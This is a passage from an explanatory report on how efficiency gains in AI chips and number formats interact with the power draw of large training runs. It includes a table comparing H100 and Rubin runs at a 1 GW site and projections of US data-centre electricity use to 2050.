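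Cost trends support the opposite view. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading supercomputers grew 1.9-fold a year, almost exactly as fast as their power. EPRI expects power per dollar of AI investment to stay roughly constant, because computing per watt and computing per dollar are improving at similar rates. If developers spend as much as they can raise, power use grows with their budgets, and a new number format doesn't change how many chips they buy or how many watts each chip needs.

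The table shows the largest training run that a site with a fixed 1 GW power supply could complete in 100 days, assuming 40% utilisation at 16-bit precision and site power of 1,500 watts per H100 or 2,500 watts per Rubin GPU.

| Chips and format | Number of GPUs | Largest run in 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16 bits | 670,000 | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 GW |
| H100, 8 bits | 670,000 | 3.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 GW |
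| Rubin, 16 bits | 400,000 | 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1 GW |
| Rubin, 8 bits | 400,000 | about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 1 GW |

*The 8-bit rows assume that multiplication takes the same share of the training step as in NVIDIA's Llama timings.*

Better chips and a narrower number format make the run more than five times as large without reducing its power draw. Developers already using all the power their grid connection can supply have a strong reason to use efficiency gains for larger runs. EPRI considers power limits less likely to have shaped plans so far, because companies were still announcing much larger sites.

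*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) models the same balance for all AI data centres in the United States. In its baseline, they use about 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, or roughly 10% of American electricity. Slow efficiency gains reduce demand somewhat. Rapid gains reduce it to levels that the paper calls implausibly low, so that case serves only as a stress test. This may mean that such rapid gains would in practice lead to much more use of AI.

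### When efficiency would reduce power

The power draw of the largest training runs will stop rising only if efficiency and duration together grow as fast as compute. If efficiency improves by 33% a year and duration grows by 15%, compute can grow by only 53% a year without raising power draw, but it has been growing by 320%. At that rate, with duration still growing by 15%, efficiency would have to improve 3.7-fold every year, which no change of number format could sustain.

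Power draw will therefore fall only if something limits compute while efficiency improves. EPRI suggests that investors may stop paying the rising costs, or that runs may reach a size beyond which further growth brings little improvement. It saw little evidence of such a plateau in 2025 but considered a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s. A binding legal limit on compute per training run would have the same effect. A limit on power alone would cap electricity demand, but efficiency gains would still increase compute.

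If compute grows more slowly, efficiency gains can still reduce the increase in power. This happens when a company orders fewer chips or requests a smaller grid connection. Once the site exists, a more efficient training run mostly frees chips for other work. EPRI expects operators to keep their clusters busy after a run ends because the hardware is so expensive. Electricity is cheap by comparison, so an operator saves little by leaving the freed chips idle.
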